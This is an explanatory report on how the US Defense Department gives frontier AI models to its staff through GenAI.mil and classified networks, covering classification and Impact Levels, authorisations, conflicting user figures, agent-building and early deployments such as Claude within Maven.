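# Giving frontier AI models to millions of government and military staff: access tiers, classification levels and the spread of military capabilities

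## What do classification levels and access tiers mean for an AI model?

On 9 December 2025 the US Department of Defense opened GenAI.mil, a web portal where its staff can use commercial AI models for unclassified work. The first was Google's Gemini for Government. In the launch release, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (Department of War, 2025), officials promised more models for "all civilians, contractors, and military personnel", a group of over three million people. (The Department also calls itself the Department of War under a 2025 executive order, though only Congress can change its legal name.) Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported that OpenAI's ChatGPT and Starshield AI's Grok joined Gemini on 31 August 2026. All three were frontier models, meaning they were among the most capable general-purpose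 AI models available at the time.

The Department is also bringing such models onto its secret and top secret networks. Officials and reporters often describe a model as "cleared" or "certified" for a classification level. The level describes the data that people may put into the system, and it is a poor guide to the model's capabilities or behavior.

### Secrecy, clearance and networks

The US government classifies information by the harm its release could do. The rules come from an executive order that President Obama signed in 2009 (the text is on the White House's *21st Century Government* page). Information is confidential if its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security, secret if the damage would be serious, and top secret if it would be "exceptionally grave". An official must be able to identify or describe that damage, and the information must concern one of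 eight subjects, including military plans, weapons systems and intelligence sources.

Controlled unclassified information, or CUI, ranks below these grades. It is unclassified information that a law, a regulation or a government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect. Personnel files and contract bids are typical examples. The federal rule for the category is *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016), in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR). Some CUI has its own handling rules, and agencies handle the rest under one uniform set, according to the National Archives' *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* page.

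A security clearance is an official finding that the government can trust a person with information up to a given grade. Before the person can see that information, the executive order also requires them to sign a non-disclosure agreement and have a need to know, meaning that their job calls for that particular information. A major with a top secret clearance therefore has no general right to read top secret documents. A few senior officials can restrict a subject further, to a "reasonably small" number of people, by creating a special access programme. They may do so only if a statute requires it, or if the threat to the information is exceptional and the normal criteria would not protect it.

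Under the order, facts that are each unclassified can also become classified when someone combines them, if the combination reveals something that meets the standard for classification. Anyone who summarises classified material must carry its markings over to the new document under their own name or identifier. Compiling and summarising are much of what people use language models for, so both rules apply often.

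The Department uses separate networks for different grades of information. Unclassified work, including CUI, runs on NIPRNet, which connects to the internet through guarded gateways. SIPRNet carries information up to secret, and JWICS, the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System, carries top secret information. In practice, offering the same model at all three levels means setting it up separately on each network.

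### Impact Levels

Commercial models run in cloud companies' data centres, so the Department's cloud rules determine where they may be used. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the Department's computing, sets the rules for suppliers in its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025). The guide's Impact Levels reflect both the sensitivity of the data and the harm that would follow if somebody leaked it, altered it or cut off access to it.

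| Impact Level | Data | Who may share the service | Usual connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public information and other unclassified information of low sensitivity | Anyone, including the general public | Internet |
| 4 | CUI and other non-public mission data | US governments at all levels and companies that support them, or the Department alone | NIPRNet for most of the Department |
| 5 | CUI that needs stronger protection, and unclassified national security systems | Federal agencies and their contractors, or the Department alone | NIPRNet for most of the Department |
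| 6 | Classified information up to secret | Federal agencies and their contractors, or the Department alone, on dedicated equipment | SIPRNet |

National security systems are computer systems that serve military command, intelligence and similar functions. They can be unclassified and still need Level 5. The official responsible for the information chooses the level it needs, and a service that passes at one level automatically qualifies for the levels below it. GenAI.mil is a Level 5 platform.

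At Level 6, the provider must keep all its infrastructure separate from the equipment that serves its other customers. But DISA expects the service to be an exact or close copy of the provider's commercial service. A model's presence on the secret network is therefore not evidence that it is more powerful than the models the public can buy.

DISA's guide covers information only up to secret. Missions above that level follow other Department policies and can use approved cloud services from the intelligence agencies. The Department nevertheless used the label "IL7" in May 2026 when it announced agreements with AI companies for its classified networks. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) called it "a semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems. According to NTD's *Pentagon Forges Partnership With Leading AI Companies* (2026), a DISA contracting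 notice of 13 April 2026 defines IL7 as "Top-Secret". Govly's *DISA Seeks Operations & Maintenance for DoD Microsoft 365 (DEOS) Environments* (2026), a commercial listing, appears to describe the same notice, in which DISA seeks a contractor to support Microsoft 365 at Levels 5, 6 and 7. DISA therefore uses the term when it buys services, but its guide for suppliers does not include the level, so outsiders cannot look up an IL7 provider's obligations there as they can for Level 6.

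### What an authorisation certifies

A commercial cloud service needs two approvals before it may hold the Department's more sensitive data. First, an accredited outside assessor tests the service against a set of security controls, DISA's own assessors review the results, and DISA decides whether to grant a provisional authorisation. This authorisation applies to that one service, not to the company behind it, and DISA can revoke it. Then an official in the organisation that wants the service considers the risk to that organisation's own data and accepts it by signing an authorisation to operate (ATO). For a service meant for the whole Department, one enterprise-wide ATO can cover everyone.

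Getting a model onto the portal can take months. According to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), work on a version of ChatGPT fit for CUI began in February 2026. An OpenAI official expected it in early July, and it went live on August 31. It is unclear how much of that time went to security approval.

The finished approval is narrow. Google Cloud's page *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization* describes the company's Level 5 authorisation as permission to process and store CUI and national security system information. DISA calls a provisional authorisation "an acknowledgement of risk". DISA's requirements cover things such as separating government data from other customers' data, vetting the provider's staff, penetration testing and reporting break-ins. None of the guide's section headings concerns the accuracy of a program's answers, as might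 be expected of a document that has to cover all kinds of cloud software. Even "integrity", one of the properties that the levels protect, means only that nobody has improperly altered the data, so a model can still invent a regulation when every security control around it works.

The launch release shows how easily certification can be confused with reliability. Officials wrote that all tools on the portal were certified for CUI and Level 5, and in the next sentence that Gemini draws on Google Search "to ensure outputs are reliable". The certification is based on the process described above, but no such process supports the reliability claim, and the release gives no test results for it.

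An ATO also does not establish that a model is safe in the sense AI researchers usually mean, such as refusing to help someone make a poison. Military Times' *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026) cites a former defence official as saying that models need security testing involving DISA and the National Security Agency before they join the portal. That testing could cover a model's behaviour as well as its servers, but the official's account does not address this. The Department may well check accuracy and safety by other means, but an ATO is not evidence of whether it does.

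### Data, users and behaviour

The Impact Level determines only what data a system may hold. Who may log in and what the model will do when asked are separate matters.

Data rules can become stricter even when the model and the service stay the same. GenAI.mil is authorised for controlled unclassified information (CUI), much of which is personal. But Military Times reports that Navy guidance forbids personally identifiable information and protected health information on the portal. A sailor and a soldier could therefore use the same model on the same Level 5 service but face different rules about what they may paste into it.

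Officials can also change who uses a model without changing the model or its level. DISA allows a Level 5 or Level 6 service to serve either the Department alone or several federal agencies, so officials could admit another agency's staff or limit access to a single command. A person with the right clearance may still have no account.

A model's behaviour depends less on the classification level than the permitted data and eligible users do. When ChatGPT and Grok arrived on the portal in August 2026, the permitted data and eligible users stayed the same, but those users could now put the same question to different models. A defence official told Nextgov that Gemini was better for searching and ChatGPT for text. (The dates are uncertain, since Breaking Defense's *ChatGPT will be available to 3 million military users on GenAI.mil* (2026) had Grok on the site by late December 2025.) Models also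 differ in their refusals, which are requests they decline because their training or an added filter treats the request as harmful. A supplier can change what a model refuses through further training or a new filter, without any change to the data rules or the user list. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) describes safeguards in the model and in the platform, "supporting all lawful uses", but that phrase does not specify which requests the model will refuse.

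An access tier is a defined group of users, together with the model version, tools, data and permissions they receive. One network can have several tiers, and a tier can change when any of its parts changes.

### One request on three networks

Suppose a logistics officer has to supply a brigade that is about to move overseas, and asks a model to draft the plan.

On GenAI.mil she can paste in stock lists, maintenance schedules and transport rules, provided that nothing goes beyond CUI. An OpenAI official has suggested similar uses, according to Military Times: reconciling supply and maintenance information, and drafting transportation requirements. Any of the Department's three million eligible staff could type the same request. She can choose among Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, all modified versions of the public models. Her main risk is breaking the compilation rule, since a fuel quantity, a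 port and an arrival date may each be unclassified but together reveal an operation. OpenAI states that data on the portal stays inside the government environment and is not used to train its public or commercial models. In that statement, OpenAI does not say whether its staff can ever read a conversation, for example to trace a fault.

On SIPRNet she can add the brigade's real destination and date, if these are secret. Other users there must have a secret clearance, a need to know and an account on that network. There are presumably far fewer of them, although Level 6 does not set their number. It is harder to tell which model she would be using. The agreements of May 2026 approved eight companies' AI for classified networks, but the announcements did not specify when the models would be available there, and a company's approval does not prove that a given version is running. OpenAI's *Our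 agreement with the Department of War* describes a cloud-only service that keeps OpenAI's own safety software in place and "cleared OpenAI personnel in the loop". The wording implies that some employees with clearances help to run or oversee the service, but it is unclear whether they would see her supply plan.

On JWICS the plan could draw on top secret intelligence about who might attack the convoy and how analysts learned this. She would need a top secret clearance and, for some of that material, admission to a special access programme. Less public information is available about this level. The May announcement named IL7 networks but also gave no dates for them, and DISA's guide does not cover this level. OpenAI's terms for classified work presumably apply here too, with the same uncertainty about who sees what.

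The officer might type the same prompt into close copies of one model and get three different plans. The higher networks give the model access to more information, so a plan from JWICS could be more useful, and more dangerous in the wrong hands, even if the model were the same.

### Hosted models, weights and spillover

In the example, the officer uses a hosted model. She types a message, a server elsewhere runs the model, and she gets text back. She can save the answers but cannot take a copy of the model. The service's operator can add a filter, replace the model or close her account, and may be able to log what she writes.

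Anybody with suitable computers and a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run the model without its supplier. They can also train it further, for instance until it stops refusing requests, and the supplier cannot recall the copy. OpenAI cites its cloud-only arrangement, with no copies "at the edge" on equipment in the field, as one reason it considers its limits enforceable. The Department is not relying on hosted models alone, however. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, told CNBC that the classified-network agreements included open-source suppliers as well as proprietary ones, which he called a new effort for the Department. With AI models, "open source" usually means that anyone may download the weights. Putting such a model on a secret network protects the data that people feed it and any extra training the Department has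 given its own copy, but it does not make the original model secret.

Whether people have the model itself or can only use it affects how far its capabilities can spread. Spillover is the spread of a military-relevant capability from its intended users to a wider group, and the term has two senses.

Frontier models give staff abilities outside their own jobs. A clerk with a capable model might draft an operations order or find a flaw in a computer network, tasks that once took a trained specialist. The Department wants this to some extent. In its launch release, it looks forward to a time when "every warfighter wields frontier AI as a force multiplier". The Department told Congress in May 2026 that nine writers in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had used GenAI.mil to produce a complete exercise order in six weeks, a job that traditionally takes a much larger staff six to nine months. If the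 comparison is fair, fewer people did the work, but they may all have been experienced planners, so the case is weak evidence that a model enables clerks to do specialists' work.

Capabilities spread outward when they reach people with no official access, such as former employees, criminals or a foreign army. A former employee can no longer log in to a hosted model but keeps what they learned from it, while a thief who copies the weights has the whole model. How much either gains depends on uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a given model than with the best alternative already available to them. For the models on GenAI.mil, that alternative is often a public version of the same product, so the uplift may be small unless the military version refuses fewer requests or comes with better tools or data.

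Classification law covers only part of this. The executive order defines access as "the ability or opportunity to gain knowledge of classified information", and the need-to-know test also concerns information. If the clerk learns how to find flaws in a network from unclassified material, neither test applies, and the order does not require any official to decide whether the clerk should have that skill.

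## How many people have access, and how many use it?

About three million people have access to GenAI.mil. Roughly 1.7 million had logged in at least once by the end of June 2026, and in September a senior official estimated that half a million used it nearly every day. Other official figures conflict with these, including 1.5 million people using it "every day" in June and more than two million in a single week in September. Most of the numbers come from conference remarks by officials and suppliers, who seldom explained what they counted as a user.

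The number of regular users matters more for spillover than the number of people with access. Someone who logged in once in December because the defence secretary told them to has probably not learned a new skill from a frontier model.

### From launch to 1.7 million

In the summer of 2025 the Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*. GenAI.mil opened that December, 54 days after the order to launch it. The 54-day figure comes from *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security’s AI Era* (2026), an essay by Joshua Marcuse for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Marcuse is director of defense strategy at Google Public Sector, the Google division behind the portal's first model, so he saw the launch from the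 inside but works for a company that benefits if people see it as a success.

Staff had little warning. On launch day, a pop-up appeared on their computers with the words "I want YOU to use AI" and a link (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*). Many employees at first suspected a hoax, a virus or a cybersecurity test, according to Breaking Defense, which cited the Department's own news service. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, wanted staff to use AI every day. He wrote to the whole workforce, "I expect every member of the department to log in, learn it", according to an official account (Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*).

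The number of GenAI.mil users rose quickly at first. Karen Dahut, chief executive of Google Public Sector, said it reached 500,000 within a week and one million within a month, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026). An undated early report from GovCIO gave roughly 800,000 unique users, which would fit between those two figures. At the start of February 2026, an official told DefenseScoop that the portal had reached 1.1 million unique users. A week later, the War Department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* gave a less exact figure of over one million.

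Some of those first million users probably came from older tools. The Air Force had run its own chatbot, NIPRGPT, since June 2024, and 700,000 people across the Department had used it before the Air Force shut it down on 31 December 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*. By February the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force had all adopted GenAI.mil as their main AI platform, and a Navy spokesperson called it "mandated" for all Navy Department users. The Army kept some of its earlier models running. The Coast Guard, which belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, was developing its own tool, Ask Hamilton, but its staff could reportedly also reach GenAI.mil from their government devices.

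Growth slowed in the spring. On 23 April, Gavin Kliger, the Department's chief data officer, told Nextgov that more than 1.3 million people were actively using the portal. The same day, Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary, told a conference that it had 1.2 million "discrete users", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026). A month later, the Department's research and engineering office still gave the total as 1.3 million in a LinkedIn post, cited in CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026).

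The reported figure jumped over the next few weeks. Emil Michael, the under secretary, put it at 1.5 million on 12 June. On 26 June the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which runs the portal, said in its own notice that over 1.6 million people "have used" it (CDAO, 2026). Four days later the office's head, Cameron Stanley, gave a figure of 1.7 million, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026). *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) reports that he gave a figure just short of that.

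On these figures, about 200,000 people joined between early February and late May, and another 400,000 in the following six weeks or so. Improvements to the portal may explain the faster growth. It gained a tool for building agents in April, and on 19 May it received Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash the same day as the public, according to CNAS. It is also possible that the May post repeated an old number, in which case growth was steadier than it looks.

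The published total stayed at 1.7 million after June. The Department repeated that figure when ChatGPT and Grok arrived on 31 August, as did James Mazol, Michael's deputy, on 22 September. Twelve weeks without growth would be strange after June's increase, so officials may have kept quoting the same figure. They do not appear to have given a newer total between October and early December 2026.

All of these figures count people who have ever used the portal, or behave as if they do, since they only go up. They include people who logged in once to comply with Hegseth's message. Officials disagree about how much pressure staff were under to use the portal. Kliger called the growth "organic" because the Department does not prescribe how people use the tools. Glassman said the same day that staff were "pressurized to use it" and that leaders were "cattle-driving" everything into the portal.

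### Daily and weekly use

Some news reports, such as Constantin's *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (2026), said GenAI.mil had 1.5 million daily users in June. The figure comes from Michael, the Pentagon's CTO, who was speaking at a Hudson Institute event, *Winning the Innovation Competition* (2026). DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* quotes him as saying that 1.5 million people, out of 3.5 million, were "using AI every day". He was talking about AI in general, in a passage about GenAI.mil. Fortune (2026) reported the same remark as 1.5 million people using AI, without "every day".

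Michael was probably speaking loosely and giving the cumulative count. Two weeks later, his Department said that just over 1.6 million people had ever used the portal. For both statements to be true, almost all of them would have had to use it every day, which is rare for a workplace tool, even among people who like it.

The Department's count of prompts, the messages that users type to a model, is also too low for 1.5 million people to have been using the models daily. CDO Magazine repeated the Department's figure of more than 57 million prompts from 1.3 million users by late May. That is about 44 prompts per user over five and a half months, or roughly two a week. If 1.5 million people had each sent one prompt every working day, they would have passed 57 million in under eight weeks.

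Mazol gave a more believable figure in September. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, reported him as saying that about half a million of the 1.7 million people who had used the portal (29 percent) were "power users" who seemed to use generative AI "pretty much every day". Mazol did not explain how the Department identified them, and his wording ("I would say", "seem to be") suggests he was estimating.

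Even half a million daily users may be too high an estimate for the spring. That many people sending one prompt each working day would have needed about 23 weeks to reach 57 million, almost exactly as long as the portal had been open when that total appeared. That would leave no prompts for the other 800,000 users. People who rely on a chatbot for daily work usually send far more than one message a day, so the daily group in May was probably well below half a million. It may have grown by September, after the portal had added two more models and been through a busy summer. A newer prompt count would help show whether it did.

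*GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) attributes the number to the Department's top AI officer. The article appeared within two days of Mazol's talk. Its weekly figure is higher than the reported total of people who have ever used the portal, so at least one of the two figures is wrong, out of date or a count of something else.

The simplest explanation is that the 1.7 million figure was out of date. It had not changed since June, and the arrival of ChatGPT, the best-known chatbot, could easily have drawn in several hundred thousand new users. But not every past user logs in each week, so if two million people really did log in during one week, the number who had ever used the portal must have been higher still, perhaps well over two-thirds of the workforce, and the figure Mazol quoted would have been badly out of date.

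The weekly number could instead count accounts on each model separately. Since 31 August one person has been able to open Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok in the same week, and would then be counted three times. Nothing public shows whether the Department counts this way. Until it publishes a definition, the claim of two million a week is unexplained, and 1.7 million is the safer minimum for how many people have tried the portal.

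### Three, three and a half or four million?

Sources also disagree about the size of the workforce, which affects the calculated share that uses GenAI.mil. The Department's releases give three million, and Michael used three and a half million. CNAS says 1.7 million users are "more than 42 percent of the total defense population", which implies about four million people.

| Users | Workforce assumed | Share | Where the figures come from |
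|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 million | 3 million | 57% | Mazol, in Harper |
| 1.7 million | 3.5 million | 49% | September's users over Michael's workforce figure |
| 1.5 million | 3.5 million | 43% | Michael, in DefenseScoop |
| 1.7 million | about 4 million | 42% | CNAS; the workforce figure follows from the percentage |
| 500,000 near-daily | 3 million | 17% | Mazol, in Harper |

The 42 percent probably comes from an earlier count. Michael's June figures, 1.5 million out of 3.5 million, work out at 42.9 percent, which fits "more than 42 percent". Marcuse or a colleague may have later updated the number of users to 1.7 million and kept the old percentage. Possibly, "total defense population", which the essay does not define, also includes groups the Department leaves out, such as more of the contractor workforce.

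OpenAI made a different mistake in its February announcement, which called GenAI.mil a platform "used by 3 million civilian and military personnel". Three million was the number of people eligible to use it. The Department celebrated its first million users that same day.

The share is unlikely to reach 100 percent. Glassman told DefenseScoop that the Department employs many mechanics and others who do not sit at a computer all day. The rate of use among office staff must therefore be higher than any percentage in the table, but no one has published the figures needed to calculate it.

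### The 80,000 baseline

Officials measure the portal's growth from a starting point of 80,000 users, but they disagree on when it had that many. Michael dated the figure to December 2025, just before the launch, and Fortune reported it as the number of people using commercial AI tools at that time. Mazol dated it to January 2025, the start of the second Trump administration, when the Department had what he called "homebrew, bespoke models" from the Air Force Research Laboratory and elsewhere.

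The December date is hard to reconcile with the use of NIPRGPT, one of those homebrew models. In September 2024, Military Times (2024) reported that more than 80,000 airmen and guardians (members of the Space Force) had experimented with it in about three months. By December 2025, 700,000 people from across the Department had used it. The Army also had its own tools, CamoGPT and Ask Sage.

The 80,000 may well be that September 2024 figure repeated in speeches without its date, though the figure covered only one tool, two services and three months. Neither Michael nor Mazol named a source for the number. Fortune's wording could also mean that 80,000 people had accounts on commercial products, with NIPRGPT's users left out because the Air Force had built that tool itself. Mazol's account does not fit that reading, since he tied the number to the homebrew models.

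The growth rate depends heavily on the baseline. Going from 80,000 to 1.5 million is a nineteenfold rise in six months. Going from NIPRGPT's 700,000 to 1.7 million is a rise of about two and a half times, and both of those figures count everyone who had ever tried the tool. GenAI.mil still grew much faster than NIPRGPT, which took a year and a half to reach a total that GenAI.mil passed within a month. But hundreds of thousands of staff were already using generative AI at work before GenAI.mil existed. Michael suggested that the portal also started fast because people were using generative AI in their private lives and "knew what it could do". GenAI.mil gave many of them an approved system for something they already did.

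### What people do with it

Nearly every use officials describe is office work. Michael mentioned job descriptions and the Department's required annual reports to Congress. Kliger's team told Nextgov about a member of Navy Recruiting Command who built a database to manage personnel and accounts, and a laboratory director at the Defense Logistics Agency who drafted statements of work, which specify what a contractor must deliver. Both examples came with claims of time saved. A person familiar with OpenAI's side of the work told Quiroz-Gutierrez that most military work is unclassified and much of it is routine paperwork in personnel, logistics and contracting. The Department suggested using Grok for supply-chain management and market research for buyers.

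The portal's tools suit this kind of work. Users can chat, upload files, have a model answer questions from them, search the web and run longer research tasks, according to CDO Magazine. CNAS reports that users had processed more than 11 million documents by August, or six or seven for each person who had tried the portal. Most NIPRGPT users were also giving it their own documents in 2024 so that its answers fitted their jobs, the Air Force Research Laboratory's chief information officer told reporters.

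On 26 June CDAO closed GAMECHANGER, a search tool for more than 50,000 defence policy documents, and sent its users to GenAI.mil, which replaced it. Later counts of GenAI.mil users may therefore include people who came to look up a regulation.

Michael said that the portal's user at this level was "the average employee", not "the warfighters in Central Command", the headquarters running operations in the Middle East. The intended uses are therefore modest, but the actual uses may not be. Officials choose which examples to share and have good reason to pick uncontroversial ones. In February, after several rounds of questions, DefenseScoop called the Department "broadly unforthcoming" about real-world use.

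Few users seem to have had much instruction. Michael said that 50,000 people had signed up for training and that there was a waiting list. The portal had about 1.5 million users at the time, so that is around 3 percent. Others may have learned from the free on-demand courses that Lopez mentions, or from using AI at home.

### The agents

In April 2026 users got Agent Designer, a Google product for building agents, which are AI models set up to carry out a task in several steps with little human involvement. Users describe in ordinary language what the agent should do, and the software sets it up without any programming on their part. Kliger described the change as a move from a chat window to "an actual platform where it can run tasks on its own". The agents may work with the same data as the rest of the portal, which brings its own security risks.

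On 23 April, about two weeks after the release, Glassman announced that users had built 100,000 agents. If each builder made only one, about one user in twelve had built an agent. Keen users probably made several, so the true share was likely smaller.

Later figures for the number of agents are inconsistent, as the user counts are. On 26 June CDAO wrote that "hundreds of thousands" had been deployed. Four days later, according to Edwards, Stanley said "more than 100,000", and CNAS was still using 100,000 in August. All three could be true if the real number was, say, 250,000 and Stanley and CNAS were quoting April's figure. Alternatively, CDAO's press office may have exaggerated.

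The number of agents built is a poor guide to how much work agents do, because it counts an agent that sorts requests for a whole command every morning the same as one that nobody uses. The tool is easy to use, so some agents will be experiments that their makers never opened again, and others may be little more than saved instructions with a few documents attached. Officials have not reported how many agents run each week, how many people share one, or how many steps a typical agent takes before a person looks at the result.

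Computing capacity may limit use before demand does. At the September conference where Mazol spoke, Stanley said that the spread of AI into everything "scares me, mainly because of capacity". He wanted the Department to match the size of the model to the job to reduce the cost of running it. Agents make that harder because a single request can trigger many model calls, while a chat message triggers one.

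### Who the users are

The Department has published almost nothing about who its users are. It has released no figures by rank, occupation, task, service or model, and none that separate contractors from soldiers and civil servants. It almost certainly has some of this information, because the portal requires a login and keeps chat histories, and Michael mentioned that his staff carry out case studies of how people use it. There may be good security reasons for not publishing the detail, since a foreign intelligence service would be interested in which commands ask about which subjects.

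Without a breakdown, though, the totals are of very little use for judging spillover. Half a million people drafting job descriptions would spread hardly any military capability, but a few thousand junior staff learning specialists' skills might spread a good deal, and a total of 1.7 million would not show how many of them there were. Contractors should be counted separately because many will go on to work for other employers.

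A useful minimum would be a table of regular users by broad occupation and by military, civilian or contractor status. The table need not reveal any single command's activity. The Department could compile it from its login records once it had defined "regular user".

### Civilian agencies

The rest of the federal government can buy AI through deals negotiated by the General Services Administration (GSA), which announced several very cheap ones in August 2025. OpenAI offered its business version of ChatGPT to any federal agency for $1 for a year, and Google offered Gemini for Government for 47 cents. In the same month, GSA opened USAi, a shared site where agencies can try models from several companies. OpenAI's offer covered only one year, so the terms may have changed since.

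Those prices were per agency, so a department with 100,000 staff and a commission with 50 could each pay the same $1. The number of deals therefore does not show how many people have accounts or how many use them. Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, told GovCIO that he had seen "a ton of experimentation and rapid adoption" at GSA. This is an insider's impression of one agency and cannot be compared with GenAI.mil's figure of 1.7 million.

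## How far have the models reached into secret and top secret networks?

By September 2026, staff were using frontier models on the Department's classified networks. The best-documented case is Maven, a military data system with more than 100,000 users. No service as broad as GenAI.mil appears to have opened on those networks, and late that month a senior official still described general access on SIPRNet and JWICS as yet to come.

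### The 30-day target

In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, Hegseth wrote that the Department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". He told CDAO to arrange deliveries so that staff could have the latest models within 30 days of public release. He also made that speed "a primary procurement criterion" for future purchases, so a supplier with a better model could lose to one that delivers faster.

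The strategy also described GenAI.mil as a way to give all three million staff access to models "at all classification levels". Many of them have no clearance for the higher networks, so Hegseth presumably meant that every level should have a version of the portal. He set no separate deadline for classified networks, where the 30-day deadline is much harder to meet.

Hegseth treated security approval as part of the delay. His list of "blockers" to remove included authorisations to operate, testing and certification. He created a monthly Barrier Removal Board with the power to waive any requirement not set by statute, and he wanted organisations to accept one another's authorisations instead of repeating the work. He acknowledged the trade-off, saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which in AI research means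 how far a model does what people intend.

President Trump extended the push to the intelligence agencies on 5 June, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He ordered agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay", but set no specific deadline. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the memorandum as "directing the rapid onboarding" of models from several suppliers. The memorandum's own wording is weaker, giving the defence secretary and the intelligence chiefs 120 days, until 3 October, to "review and update procurement processes" so that rapid onboarding could happen, and an agency could have met that deadline without putting any new model on a classified network.

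The memorandum also gave agencies the same 120 days to start joint exchanges of data and models that staff on several separate networks could reach. If the exchanges work, one agency could adopt a model that another has already prepared for top secret use. In the same memorandum, Trump ordered agencies to ensure that no company can disable a model the military depends on, or "materially modify" it, without the government's knowledge and approval. That order protects users from a sudden change in the middle of an operation, but it makes the 30-day target harder to meet, because AI companies change their models often and the government must now approve each material change.

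### ChatGPT took seven months and Gemini took none

The delay between announcement and launch can vary widely on the unclassified portal. ChatGPT went live there on 31 August, 203 days after the Department announced it and "after months of security testing", according to Defense One. In mid-June, Kelley and Konkel (2026) were still reporting an early July launch in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’*. The first version offered only chat, file uploads, projects and custom GPTs (chatbots that users set up with their own instructions), and the Department planned to add other features over time, Vincent reported.

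Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash to the public and to the Department on the same day, 19 May. Marcuse, the Google executive who wrote the CNAS essay, called this "an unprecedented event" and expects simultaneous release to become normal. He credits the administration's pressure to shorten delays but does not explain how Google and the Department achieved the simultaneous release.

Officials do not appear to have explained the difference either. The most likely reason is that the Department authorises a service rather than a company or a model. Google's service had been on the portal since December, so in May the company was adding a model to an approved service. OpenAI was adding a new service, with its own storage, file handling and user accounts to test. If this is right, the next version of ChatGPT should arrive far sooner than the first, and the 30-day target is realistic for suppliers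 already on the portal but very ambitious for new ones.

Other causes are possible. Google may have given the Department early access to the model so that approval could begin before its release. OpenAI may have had engineering problems unrelated to security. A new system did not necessarily take seven months, since GenAI.mil itself opened with Gemini 54 days after the launch order, although Google may have completed much of the approval work before the order.

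It is also hard to say whether ChatGPT missed the 30-day target, which is counted from a model's public release, not from the announcement of a deal. If OpenAI kept updating the military version during testing, the model that went live in August could have been only a few weeks old.

Staff who have the newest model also cannot do everything with it that the public can. At a conference in September, an official complained that GenAI.mil does not work inside an email inbox and has no API, the interface through which other software can call a model. The official also said "I can't build agents", although the portal has an Agent Designer. The official may have meant the more capable agents that programmers build through an API.

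### Claude inside Maven

Anthropic's Claude was the first of the models to reach classified networks. Scientific American dates its arrival to late 2024. It was supplied through Palantir, a software company whose Maven Smart System gathers military and intelligence data in one place and helps staff sort and analyse it. Of the four companies whose models the Department first planned for GenAI.mil, only Anthropic also had a model in classified work at the time, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*.

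Claude's deployment was limited. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Scientific American that it worked more like a chatbot than an agent. It ran "on top" of existing software in a few tightly controlled parts of a classified environment, and was not connected to anything that could fire a weapon.

Stanley, the head of CDAO, said US forces used Maven in Iran for strikes involving 13,000 targets over 38 days, or about 340 a day. His remark appears in *Drawing the Line* (2026), a review by China's Fudan University of Western press reports and official documents. The review also relays a report that US forces used Claude, through Palantir, in the January operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela. Stanley's figures cover Maven as a whole, and how much of the targeting work involved a language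 model is not public. Kahn's description suggests that Claude summarised information and answered questions for people who then made the decisions.

A Pentagon official said in September that more than 100,000 personnel use Maven, according to a headline alongside Harper's report. That is about 6 percent of the number who have tried GenAI.mil. It is the closest thing to a public figure for classified use, but it is rough. It presumably includes people who use Maven but never its language models, and it may count everyone who has ever had an account.

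### Eight companies in May

The arrangement with Anthropic broke down in February 2026 over whether the company could bar certain uses of Claude. The Department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to remove its products. That same week xAI, the maker of Grok, became the second company approved for classified settings, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that within hours of the Department's move against Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal that would in effect replace Claude with ChatGPT on classified systems.

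On 1 May the Department announced agreements with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX to run their AI on secret and top secret networks. It added Oracle a few hours later. The agreements do not cover eight rival frontier models. Michael described Microsoft and Amazon Web Services as infrastructure companies, and Oracle probably belongs with them. SpaceX was presumably included for Grok. Reflection is a young company that NVIDIA backs.

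The announcement made the agreements sound further along than they were. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were already on contract while others were still finalising the details. DefenseScoop asked whether all eight had full authorisation to operate on the classified networks and got no reply. So in May, "cleared for classified networks" could mean anything from a running service to an agreement to start the paperwork.

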